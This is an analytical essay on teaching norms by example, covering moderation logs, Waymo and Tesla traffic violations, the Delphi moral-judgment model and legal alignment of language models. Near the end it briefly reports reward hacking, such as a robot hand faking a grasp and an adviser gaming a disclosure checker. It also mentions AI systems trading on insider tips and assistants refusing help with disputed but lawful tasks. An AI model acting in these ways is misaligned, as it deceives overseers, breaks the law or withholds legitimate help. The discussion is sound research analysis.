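All these systems treat the moderator's decision as the correct answer. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 subreddits. About one in seven actions belonged to a case in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions. The subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so disagreement may be less common elsewhere.

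Disputes were more likely over trolling, where a moderator has to guess the user's intention, than over formatting. When one human moderator overruled another, the one who prevailed had 51 more days of experience on average. Freitas dos Santos's learners would treat such a reversal as new evidence of the community's view, although it may only correct a beginner's mistake.

The best of six language models scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute, and about 0.51 on cases they had disputed. Approvals and removals were equally common in the test, so the second score is close to chance. None of the six was among the strongest models available in 2026, and stronger ones may do better. But if two moderators would decide the same comment differently, no model can predict both decisions from the comment's text.

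### Comments that nobody removed

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the comments moderators left up may include violations they missed. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 comments break a rule and moderators remove 50 of them. The other 30 are recorded in the data as acceptable. A system that correctly flagged all 80 would be scored as wrongly flagging 30, while one that flagged only the 50 removed comments would get a perfect score.

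If the oversights are random, a learner with enough data can still find the pattern, because similar comments usually get removed. Systematic oversights are worse, as with the officials who checked only some benefit claimants' savings.

*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a vandalism detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for structured data. The detector learns to predict which changes people will revert. If editors scrutinise anonymous users more closely, they will revert more of those users' bad changes, and the detector may learn to treat anonymity itself as a sign of vandalism. The developers checked for bias against anonymous users and tried to reduce it.

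### Learning from the system's own verdicts

Bots make many of the decisions in moderation logs, and they took 44% of all actions in Alipour and colleagues' data. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, compared with 31% when a human acted first. Many of the bots searched for keywords. One removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word matched "tren", part of a filter for a banned topic.

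Suppose such a filter removes 100 harmless comments containing "entrenched", and moderators have time to restore 40. The log then has 60 removals and 40 approvals, and a model trained on it would learn to remove these comments. If the moderators had restored 60, the model would have learned to accept them. The amount of checking changes what the model learns, even though the community's norm stays the same. If moderators trust the new model more than the old filter and check it less, the next log will contain more wrongful removals.

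Automated labels can also enter the data more directly. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a moderation system whose developers used GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, to label each removed comment with the rule it had broken. They told it to choose the most likely rule even if it was unsure or found no violation, then trained other models on the labels. A comment that a moderator had removed by mistake would therefore become a training example of a specific violation.

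This kind of feedback can also affect the Wikipedia systems. In the 2023 design, the system blocks a suspected violation before other members see it, then tells the author why and invites a correction. Any member can report vandalism that the system missed, but often only the author will know about a wrongful block, and a newcomer may leave instead of arguing. Later training data would then contain more corrections of missed vandalism than of wrongful blocks.

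Communities can limit the problem by recording whether a person or a machine made each decision, and by training only on decisions that a person has reviewed. But the system's decision may still influence the reviewer. Moderators could avoid this by judging a random sample of comments without seeing the system's decisions. The sample would include comments that nobody had flagged, so moderators could also use it to estimate how many violations both they and the system had missed.

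## Self-driving cars and traffic law

A self-driving car has to apply traffic law within seconds, usually before anyone can check its decision. A mistake can kill someone, whereas a wiki's members can restore an edit that a system removed by mistake. In other ways, traffic law looks easy for a machine to handle, because there isn't much of it, it changes slowly, and most of its rules are precise so that drivers can coordinate quickly. In 2017 Henry Prakken, who studies AI and law, examined how a self-driving car could comply with Dutch traffic rules.

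### Three designs

Prakken compared three designs. In regimentation, engineers guarantee in advance that the car cannot behave unlawfully, for example by checking a model of its behaviour against a formal model of the law. In the reasoning design, the car stores the rules and works out what they require as it drives. In the training design, the car practises in many situations until it drives lawfully, without ever reasoning about the law, and engineers then test it.

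Regimentation gives the strongest assurance of compliance, but only in situations that engineers can predict, and they can't predict many of the situations that arise on city streets. Training works in a wider range of situations but doesn't guarantee that the car will comply.

A car that reasons has to deal with conflicting rules. Dutch drivers must keep to the right, but not in a traffic jam on a motorway, and a police officer's instructions override both rules. A program can rank the three rules or write the exceptions into them:

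must_keep_right ← on_public_road, not exception

exception ← on_motorway, in_traffic_jam

exception ← officer_signals_otherwise

Prakken considered this part of the problem essentially solved. He thought the other two designs also needed a formal version of the law, because engineers must have something to check the car's conduct against, and reading a single rule without its exceptions can lead to the wrong conclusion. Courts occasionally decide which rule takes priority when the legislation does not. In 2002, for instance, the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the duty to give way during special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, overrides all the other priority rules.

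### As far right as possible

Some of the Dutch rules have open texture. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which means as far right as is reasonable in the traffic at the time, not as far as the car can physically go. Drivers must also stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to reasonably do so.

Prakken pointed out that a designer doesn't need the full meaning of such a term, only a policy that complies with the law. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and can brake firmly at 5 m/s². It needs 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 19 metres to stop. Its designer could make it stop for every yellow light that is at least 19 metres away. A court might excuse a driver who carried on from 25 metres, but the designer doesn't need to know whether it would.

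This kind of caution isn't enough to satisfy the most open-textured Dutch rule, which forbids conduct that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. The rule covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it creates an exception to any specific rule that would be dangerous to obey. But a car that is too careful breaks the rule by impeding traffic. In 2015 police in California stopped a Google car that was driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had limited its speed to 25 mph for safety, and the police thought the car was breaking a similar Californian rule.

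Prakken thought that training a car on decided cases would not produce a reliable model of what counts as danger. Such training requires a known and stable set of relevant factors, many cases, and little noise or inconsistency among them. Bench-Capon's benefit claims met all three requirements because he had invented the benefit, but Dutch traffic cases did not.

Many of those cases concern drivers who hit a cyclist or pedestrian and claim that they could not have prevented it. Courts rarely accept this claim if the victim was under 14. For older victims, they ask whether the victim's mistake was so improbable that the driver didn't have to allow for it, and the answer can depend on local habits. One court remarked that cycling without lights in the dark is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. A learner would need to know this and many other facts that nobody has listed. Prakken suggested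 using the cases to create test situations instead.

### Rare events and missing reasons

Car companies have far more recordings of driving than courts have judgments. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, describe three difficulties with learning lawful conduct from examples of this kind:

- Collisions are rare, so no set of examples will cover all the situations that lead to them.
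- The examples don't contain the values behind the right decision, which the car would need in a new situation.
- A car that has learned from examples cannot justify what it did, although a court may need to know why it did it.

The first problem is hard to avoid. If a dangerous situation occurs once in every million kilometres, ten million kilometres of recordings will contain about ten examples. Engineers can simulate more examples, but only of situations somebody has thought of. The second problem is less absolute than Reed and colleagues suggest, since Bench-Capon's networks learned conditions from near misses that they had not learned from ordinary claims. But traffic involves many more relevant facts than a benefit with six conditions.

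Prakken was less worried about the third. A car's main task is to drive lawfully, and he thought a log of its internal actions might be enough if a case came to court. Such a log can show, for example, that the car classified a police officer as an ordinary pedestrian, but it may not show why a trained network did so.

### Copying drivers who break the rules

Recordings of human driving also contain a lot of unlawful conduct. Reed and colleagues note that speeding is common, and that a minor offence rarely leads to a charge if the police didn't see it and nobody crashed. If no sanction follows, a recording of an offence looks the same as a recording of permitted conduct.

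Suppose that 100 drivers reach an empty junction with a stop sign. Eighty roll through at 4 mph and 20 stop. A car that learns from them could imitate them in several ways:

| What the car copies | What it does | How often it breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A driver picked at random | rolls or stops | 80% |
| The most common behaviour | rolls at 4 mph | 100% |
| The drivers' average speed | rolls at 3.2 mph | 100% |

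In the last two cases, the car is less law-abiding than the people it learned from.

A designer could delete the recordings of drivers who rolled through the stop sign, but only by already knowing the rule. The remaining recordings may still mislead, because people are more likely to stop at real junctions if another car is coming, and the self-driving car might learn to stop for traffic instead of for the sign. It needs near-miss examples in which somebody stopped at an empty junction. Inverse constraint learning would not solve the problem, because it assumes that the drivers obeyed the law.

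Tesla's engineers programmed its cars' rolling stops, although the behavior looks like a result of imitation. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars with a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which could take them through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. A car did this only if the setting was on, visibility was good, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Tesla removed the function with a software update.

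The company had therefore chosen to let its cars commit a violation common among human drivers under specific conditions. It has since replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on human driving. If that network learned to roll through stop signs, engineers would have no list of conditions to delete.

### Two obligations at a school bus

Companies can combine Prakken's designs. Reed and colleagues describe hybrid systems in which deep learning recognises objects and handles routine control such as lane-keeping, while explicit rules keep the car within the law. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had to explain publicly how one part of its system interfered with another.

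Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reviewed footage from its own bus cameras. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the footage showed repeated violations by Waymo cars. The district had documented 19 by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo from Topka, an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

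Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, its software could conclude that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the way. In the notation of deontic logic, the two obligations were:

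O(stay stopped | a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out)

O(move on | the car is impeding a priority vehicle)

The second feature already existed, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way and prioritized moving on over staying stopped.

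An update to a different part of the system caused the cars to start breaking a rule, even though neither the law nor the feature had changed. Explicit rules can therefore fail if the predictions they rely on change. The recall report doesn't specify which parts Waymo had trained and which it had programmed. But a formal version of the law could have helped engineers notice the missing priority, because the two obligations require opposite actions.

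Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected cars so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

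### After the update

Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation. One of them, on the morning of 12 January, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

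An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

This time the car had stopped and requested the fact that the norm depended on, but a person gave it the wrong answer. A remote assistant is a sensible safeguard in doubtful cases only if the assistant sees the scene better than the car does. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March.

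Waymo also tried to collect better data through a joint effort with the Austin district covering various light patterns and conditions, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Recordings of illegal passing were already plentiful. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Austin had recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo's new data seems to have been meant to help the cars recognise when the norm applies, rather than to teach them the norm itself.

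The school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school, and Austin repeated its request in January. This would have been a form of regimentation, since keeping the cars off the road at those times would have made it impossible for them to pass a school bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. In Austin's count up to January, at least 14 of the 23 incidents came before the update, so NHTSA must know of many incidents that Austin did not count. The total is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points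 out that the inquiry is not a finding that the update failed.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. This suggests an improvement, but a citation requires somebody to notice and report the violation, and the violations in Austin came to light only because the school district checked its cameras.

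### Closed lanes and hand signals

Road works create temporary norms. A lane that was open in the afternoon may be closed at night, and a car's stored map may not show the change. Dutch law gives temporary signs priority over permanent ones and puts an officer's instructions above both. This order is easy to write down, but the car still has to recognise the sign or the officer. In 2014 the journalist Lee Gomes reported that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels, so it could avoid hitting a police officer but would miss the officer's signal to stop.

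Waymo's cars had similar difficulties in 2026. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 of them after 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed construction zones on highways (Popa, 2026, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it starting 11 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

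The department said the new incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions introduced after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused its freeway rides in other states too. It then issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

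Closures and hand signals are difficult for a learner because each one looks a little different and most recorded driving contains neither. An ordinary recording of a freeway lane shows thousands of cars using it lawfully, but the car must not do the same when a few cones close the lane or someone raises a hand to stop traffic.

### When to break a rule

Obeying every traffic rule isn't always safest. A driver may have to cross a line to pass a broken-down lorry or go through a red light to make way for an ambulance. Prakken described good driving as guided by rules rather than governed by them. He also noted that many justified violations aren't really illegal, because the law has general exceptions. Under Dutch law, for example, a driver may go through a red light if it is safe to do so and necessary to get an injured person to hospital.

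The Law Commission of England and Wales asked for views on letting automated cars speed or drive onto the pavement, and received 178 responses. Reed and colleagues summarise the published responses. Some respondents would never let an automated car speed, partly because any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it for five or ten seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives. Opponents argued that a car that needs to speed should not have begun to overtake. Most respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about a third would let it do so to keep traffic moving.

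Reed and colleagues conclude that a list of rules cannot settle such cases. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that gives each possible action a value, so that the car can choose the one with the highest. Suppose that finishing an overtaking manoeuvre within the speed limit carries a 2% risk of a collision, while speeding for five seconds reduces it to 0.5%. The function gives a collision a value of −1,000:

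| Penalty for speeding | Value of obeying the limit | Value of speeding | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20 | −10 | speed |
| 20 | −20 | −25 | obey |

Whoever sets the penalty decides when the car breaks the law. Reed and colleagues argue that the legislature should set it, after public consultation, because the legislature is accountable to voters and the car cannot learn the right values from human behaviour. They report that developers also want guidance. Without it, cars from different companies might behave differently in the same emergency. Reed and colleagues reject a proposal to let passengers choose, since a passenger who put their own safety first might cause a pedestrian's death.

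Their argument about who should decide is stronger than their argument for a single formula. Alcaraz's objection to putting violations and rewards on one scale applies here, because a large enough saving in time could outweigh any fixed penalty unless the legislature gave safety strict priority. The formula also depends on accurate estimates of risk. Waymo's cars drove past school buses to avoid blocking them, breaking one rule for a legitimate purpose, but the software had misjudged the situation.

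Written exceptions for situations that a car can recognise reliably would be safer. Regulators could test each one and withdraw it if it caused harm. Prakken similarly proposed that government, industry and possibly insurers develop shared standards for vague terms. Tesla's rolling stop was a narrow exception of this kind, but Tesla had chosen it for its own customers and the law didn't allow it. A self-driving car also records its speed continuously, so regulators would have to decide how to treat thousands of small offences that police would never have noticed in a human driver.

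### Violations and crashes

In December 2025, Waymo defended its cars by saying that they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If the comparison is fair, replacing human drivers with these cars would prevent many injuries, even if the cars sometimes break the law. Banning them all because of the school bus incidents could then do more harm than good.

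But a low overall crash rate doesn't show how the cars behave around school buses, because those encounters make up a tiny part of their driving. Human drivers committed most of Austin's violations, but that doesn't show how the cars behave around buses either. Suppose that human drivers met a stopped bus a million times and passed it illegally 5,000 times, while Waymo's cars met one 2,000 times and passed it illegally 20 times. Human drivers would account for more than 99% of the violations, but Waymo's cars would break the rule twice as often per encounter. A fair comparison requires the number of stopped buses that each group met.

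The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that passing the buses was safe. Even if one in ten such passes ended in a collision, there would still be a 7% chance of no collisions in 25 passes. The rule requires drivers to wait even when they see no child, because a child may be hidden behind the bus.

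## Language models taught by court opinions and moral judgments

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. People can describe a case to it in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts to record in a table, as Bench-Capon did for his benefit claims. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of judged cases. The verdicts can come from the public, whose opinions are cheap to collect, or from courts, whose decisions carry authority and usually come with reasons.

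### Delphi and its crowd

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that responded to a typed description of an act with a short verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training data, 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments called the Commonsense Norm Bank. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examines the sources of this data. Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the verdicts. These workers were overwhelmingly white and American in the original data sets that describe them.

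Delphi matched the crowd's verdict on 92.8% of test examples it had not trained on. GPT-3, a general-purpose OpenAI model of the time, matched 60.2%. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.5% for the later GPT-4. All these models are now old, and Delphi had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same data sets.

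Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with a thousandth of its training data, probably because its developers started from a model that could already answer common-sense questions. The type of example also mattered. In one experiment, they trained one version only on simple acts such as "speaking", and another on a seventh as many examples, some of which included a context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The smaller set produced 89.7% accuracy and the larger one 87.1%. Bench-Capon's near misses had a similar advantage over ordinary claims.

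### Same act, different words

Delphi handled many exceptions. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. But a change of wording could also change its verdict for no good reason. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it found spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers as admitting that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, with the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

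Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When the statements were reworded to say that people *should* have each right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues treat every disagreement as bias, but some of the difference between the two rates may arise because "have the right" can also describe how the world is, and many poor people are denied their rights.

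The training labels were ambiguous too. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", although doing so is unwise rather than immoral. It also gave the verdict "you shouldn't" for Mormons drinking coffee and for pregnant women drinking coffee. The first verdict presumably reflects a religious rule and the second medical advice, but a user who sees only the verdict can't tell which kind of norm it reflects.

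### The average of many opinions

Talat and colleagues' main objection is that Delphi turns average opinion into moral advice. They recall a contest in which people guessed an ox's weight and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that somebody could check, but moral questions have no such check, and the majority can be prejudiced, as it is against Roma people in parts of Europe. Moral views also change because people dissent from accepted ones, as opponents of slavery did. Talat and colleagues argue that a model trained on existing judgments leaves no room for this kind of debate.

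Averaging also hides disagreement. If 95% of workers condemn one act and 55% condemn another, a system that returns the majority view will label both wrong.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say, and that publishing the judgments doesn't mean endorsing them. They cite a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding patterns in many people's moral judgments, and argue that learning from examples leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing rules does. They accept that the crowd's prejudices need correcting, and note that Rawls later added principles of justice for this purpose.

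Talat and colleagues had already rejected the descriptive defence, because a moral verdict tells people what they ought to do. Delphi's wording supports them, since it outputs verdicts such as "it's wrong" rather than descriptions such as "most of the American workers surveyed would call this wrong." The institute added a disclaimer to the website within days of the launch, and soon afterwards it added terms that users had to accept. The 2025 paper describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants.

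That paper also presents two revisions of Delphi. For one, Delphi+, the developers collected new crowd judgments on questions from the public that Delphi had got wrong, then retrained the model. This reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The other revision, a hybrid, adds explicit reasoning. It rephrases a situation, splits it into parts, and collects verdicts on each version and part from Delphi and from ten moral rules, including one against killing. It then searches for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. For example, Delphi judged "mass genocide for greater good" neutral but judged paraphrases of it negatively, and the rule against killing agreed with the negative verdicts. The hybrid can therefore reject the neutral verdict, which contradicts the others. This works only if Delphi judges most of the paraphrases correctly or a rule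 covers the case.

### From crowds to courts

In *Law Informs Code*, the legal scholar John Nay (2023) proposes law as the source of verdicts for teaching models. He argues that surveys, crowd labels and the beliefs of AI developers all lack an authoritative way to combine people's views, while courts can settle disagreements and, in a democracy, the law they apply has public backing. Nay concedes that law also reflects who has held political power.

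Nay is particularly interested in legal standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, specifies what to do, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves more to judgment. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) concentrates on one standard, fiduciary duty, which requires people such as company directors and investment advisers to act in the interests of those they serve.

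Nay imagines a woman who asks an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser makes extremely risky investments, because a small chance of a fortune raises the average. She then asks it to maximise her chance of retiring with at least a comfortable sum. The adviser buys assets that are worth a lot on paper but that she can't sell without driving down their price. No list of instructions would cover every such mistake. If she adds "serve as a fiduciary to me", she refers the adviser to a large body of conduct that courts have already judged.

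Court opinions are suited to teaching language models norms because they describe the circumstances, what somebody did and how the court judged it. Nay suggests using them in reinforcement learning, with the court's judgment as the reward. He expects a machine to need a lot of resources to learn legal standards but few to apply them afterwards, because standards extend to situations that nobody listed.

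### Five hundred opinions on fiduciary duty

To test how well language models understood the standard, Nay obtained more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. He then used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to turn each opinion into a series of steps. Each step had a situation, an action and a label marking the court's view of the action as positive, negative or unclear. Nay had the same model check the results and removed the opinions it was not confident about. Just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps each.

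He then gave three models the situation and the action and asked them for the label. He scored only steps labelled positive or negative. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always gave the same one would have scored about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | gave no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

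The oldest model could score below 50% because "unsure" was also a possible answer. All three models are long obsolete, so their scores don't show what models can do now. Nay expected models to understand legal standards better as their general ability improved, and the trend in the table fits this.

However, the labels have faults that would also affect a better model's score. Nay's example is an opinion about a bank's pension plan. In three of its six steps, the situation begins with the plaintiffs' allegations and the label is negative, even though courts often discuss allegations before anyone has proved them. One of the actions reads "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", so a model could guess the label from the word "failed" without knowing any law.

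The model with the highest score had also written the labels, which may have given it an advantage. Nay called the results provisional and planned to have paralegals check the data. The test also required each model to give only the court's conclusion, not the reasons that distinguish an opinion from a bare verdict.

### Three uses of law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field that has grown out of such proposals. It defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods, and distinguishes three uses of law.

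The first use takes the content of the law as a target for the system's behavior. For example, an AI agent that builds a website would respect copyright even if copyright law places no duties on the agent. The second borrows legal methods of interpretation. Suppose a developer tells a system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. The system would interpret the instruction by looking at similar past cases and the instruction's purpose. The third borrows legal structures. An assistant that handles a user's money could follow the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. It would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when an instruction was unclear.

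An AI system that knows the law won't necessarily follow it. A model might explain the ban on insider trading perfectly and still trade on a tip, and Kolt and colleagues note that some AI systems have already engaged in insider trading. They found that most legal tests for AI models measured how well the models perform legal tasks. The tests of compliance mainly covered narrow areas, such as European data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

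They therefore propose tests of what agents do. In the website example, researchers would check whether the agent copied protected material and whether it tried to get permission. They would repeat the task because an agent may behave differently each time, and they would run it with and without giving the agent access to legal documents. They would also have people do the task, since a violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often humans break the same law.

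Another open question is how systems find the facts that matter. In Nay's test, a model had already reduced a long opinion to a few sentences, but a deployed agent might have to notice a conflict of interest among hundreds of emails, none of which mentions fiduciary duty. Kolt and colleagues suggest measuring this ability too.

### Training data and precedent

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025), an essay written in 2024, compares language models with judges. In this comparison, training data is like precedent and the model's output is like a court's holding. A judge looks for a pattern in past decisions and extends it to the new case, and a model likewise finds patterns in its training data and extends them to the user's request.

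When past decisions support several answers, judges turn to considerations such as justice or policy. Caputo sees alignment training as bringing such considerations to models. The most likely continuation of a request for an anthrax recipe may be the recipe, so developers train the model to weigh the harm it would cause.

Learning from training data resembles following precedent only in part. Precedent binds judges even when they disagree with it, because of the authority of the court that set it. Training data has no such authority, and it can include overruled decisions, losing arguments and courtroom novels, and a model learns patterns from all of them. A judge's decision can also become a precedent immediately, whereas a model's output affects later outputs only if somebody stores it or trains on it.

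Caputo pairs two alignment methods with two theories of law. Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Caputo relates it to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles. Case-based alignment uses a collection of judged cases, and Caputo relates it to Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning as analogy. He argues that rules and cases should interact more closely, because cases show what a rule means in practice. He later began working with researchers who develop case-based methods.

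### Giving a model past cases

Suppose a panel applying the instruction to respect privacy has judged two requests. It rejected an employer's request to identify an anonymous critic, because the employer might retaliate. It approved a shopper's request to find out which company was behind an anonymous account praising the company's products, because customers should know when they are reading an advertisement. A model can learn more from these cases than from the word "privacy". But if a user wants to identify an anonymous landlord who posts abuse about tenants, the model still has to decide which case is closer. The panel's reasons help it decide, as a court's reasons do in Horty's model of precedent.

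The simplest way to use such cases is to put them in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Delphi's developers did this with GPT-3 for comparison, and the example judgments raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 82.8%. In the Reddit tests, similar past cases also improved Jev's choice of rule.

Jev's result suggests that cases can add something to a rule's text, but neither it nor GPT-3's result shows that cases work better than written rules. GPT-3's prompt contained no rules to compare the examples with, and Jev had the rules whether or not it was given past cases. Rules can also be improved directly. Kolt and colleagues describe research from 2025 that treated the principles of Constitutional AI like statutes, using legal canons of interpretation and a process for refining ambiguous rules.

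Cases in a prompt are easier to revise than knowledge stored in a model's weights. If the panel changes its mind about the shopper, somebody can replace that case, and the next answer can follow the new decision without retraining. The method depends on how well the system finds relevant cases.

### Rewards from formal law

Developers also train models with rewards that a program can verify, for instance by checking the answer to a sum. In principle, a program that contains a formal version of the law could supply such a reward. Kolt and colleagues discuss translating laws into code and include formal guarantees among the possible levels of assurance. Part of an adviser's duty might look like this:

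breach(A) ← conflict_of_interest(A), not disclosed(A)

During training, the agent would lose reward whenever the program derived a breach. A computer could prove properties of the program, for example that no set of facts makes an act both a breach and not a breach, or that disclosing a conflict always prevents a breach under this rule.

A proof that a program follows its formal rule cannot show that the rule matches the law. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers independently automated simple speed limits. Their programs produced significantly different numbers and types of citations from the same driving data. A proof could have shown that each program did what its programmer specified, even though the programmers had interpreted the speed limits differently.

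Open-textured terms such as "disclosed" cause a further difficulty. The program's result depends on whether the adviser disclosed the conflict, and a sentence on page 90 of a contract may not count. If a person or another model decides this and is right nine times out of ten, the reward will be wrong in a tenth of the cases that depend on it, even if the proof is sound. The designer could substitute a precise test, such as disclosure in the first paragraph of a letter, but the proof would then apply to that test, which may be stricter or looser than the law.

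An agent can also learn to exploit mistakes in its reward. Nay describes a robot hand that human evaluators were training to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. An adviser with a faulty reward might similarly learn to write disclosures that satisfy the checker but that clients never notice.

### When courts change their minds

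A model trained on past judgments may keep applying an interpretation that courts have abandoned. Suppose 1,000 opinions apply one reading of a law, the highest court then replaces that reading, and 20 later opinions apply the new one. Lower courts have to follow the new reading immediately, but 98% of the opinions still apply the old one. A model that gave every opinion equal weight would get the law wrong.

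Kolt and colleagues reply that law is better suited to change than most alignment targets, because legislatures amend it and courts reinterpret it through established procedures. They acknowledge that AI systems would have to keep up, and suggest databases of current law that a system can consult while it works. This is a good answer for statutes and important rulings, but it is less effective when judges apply the same words a little differently each year without any single decision marking the change.

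AI systems could also slow changes in how courts interpret the law. Suppose a court ruled long ago that publishing a photograph of a building infringes the architect's copyright, and many lawyers think the ruling is wrong. If every AI assistant refuses to help publish such photographs, fewer people will publish them, fewer architects will sue, and courts will have fewer chances to reconsider the ruling. Kolt and colleagues worry about systems that never contest an entrenched interpretation. An assistant could instead tell the user that the ruling is disputed and explain the risks of ignoring it.

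Another risk arises if AI systems help write the law. Judges may use models to draft opinions, and developers may then train new models on those opinions. As with the moderation bots, the training data would increasingly come from earlier systems. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the role of AI in lawmaking and leaving consequential decisions to humans.

### Unjust laws and lawful wrongs

Court opinions would teach a model little about the many wrongs that the law rarely punishes, such as lying to a friend or humiliating a guest. Delphi's data covers this kind of everyday conduct much better. Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a minimum that other alignment methods should add to.

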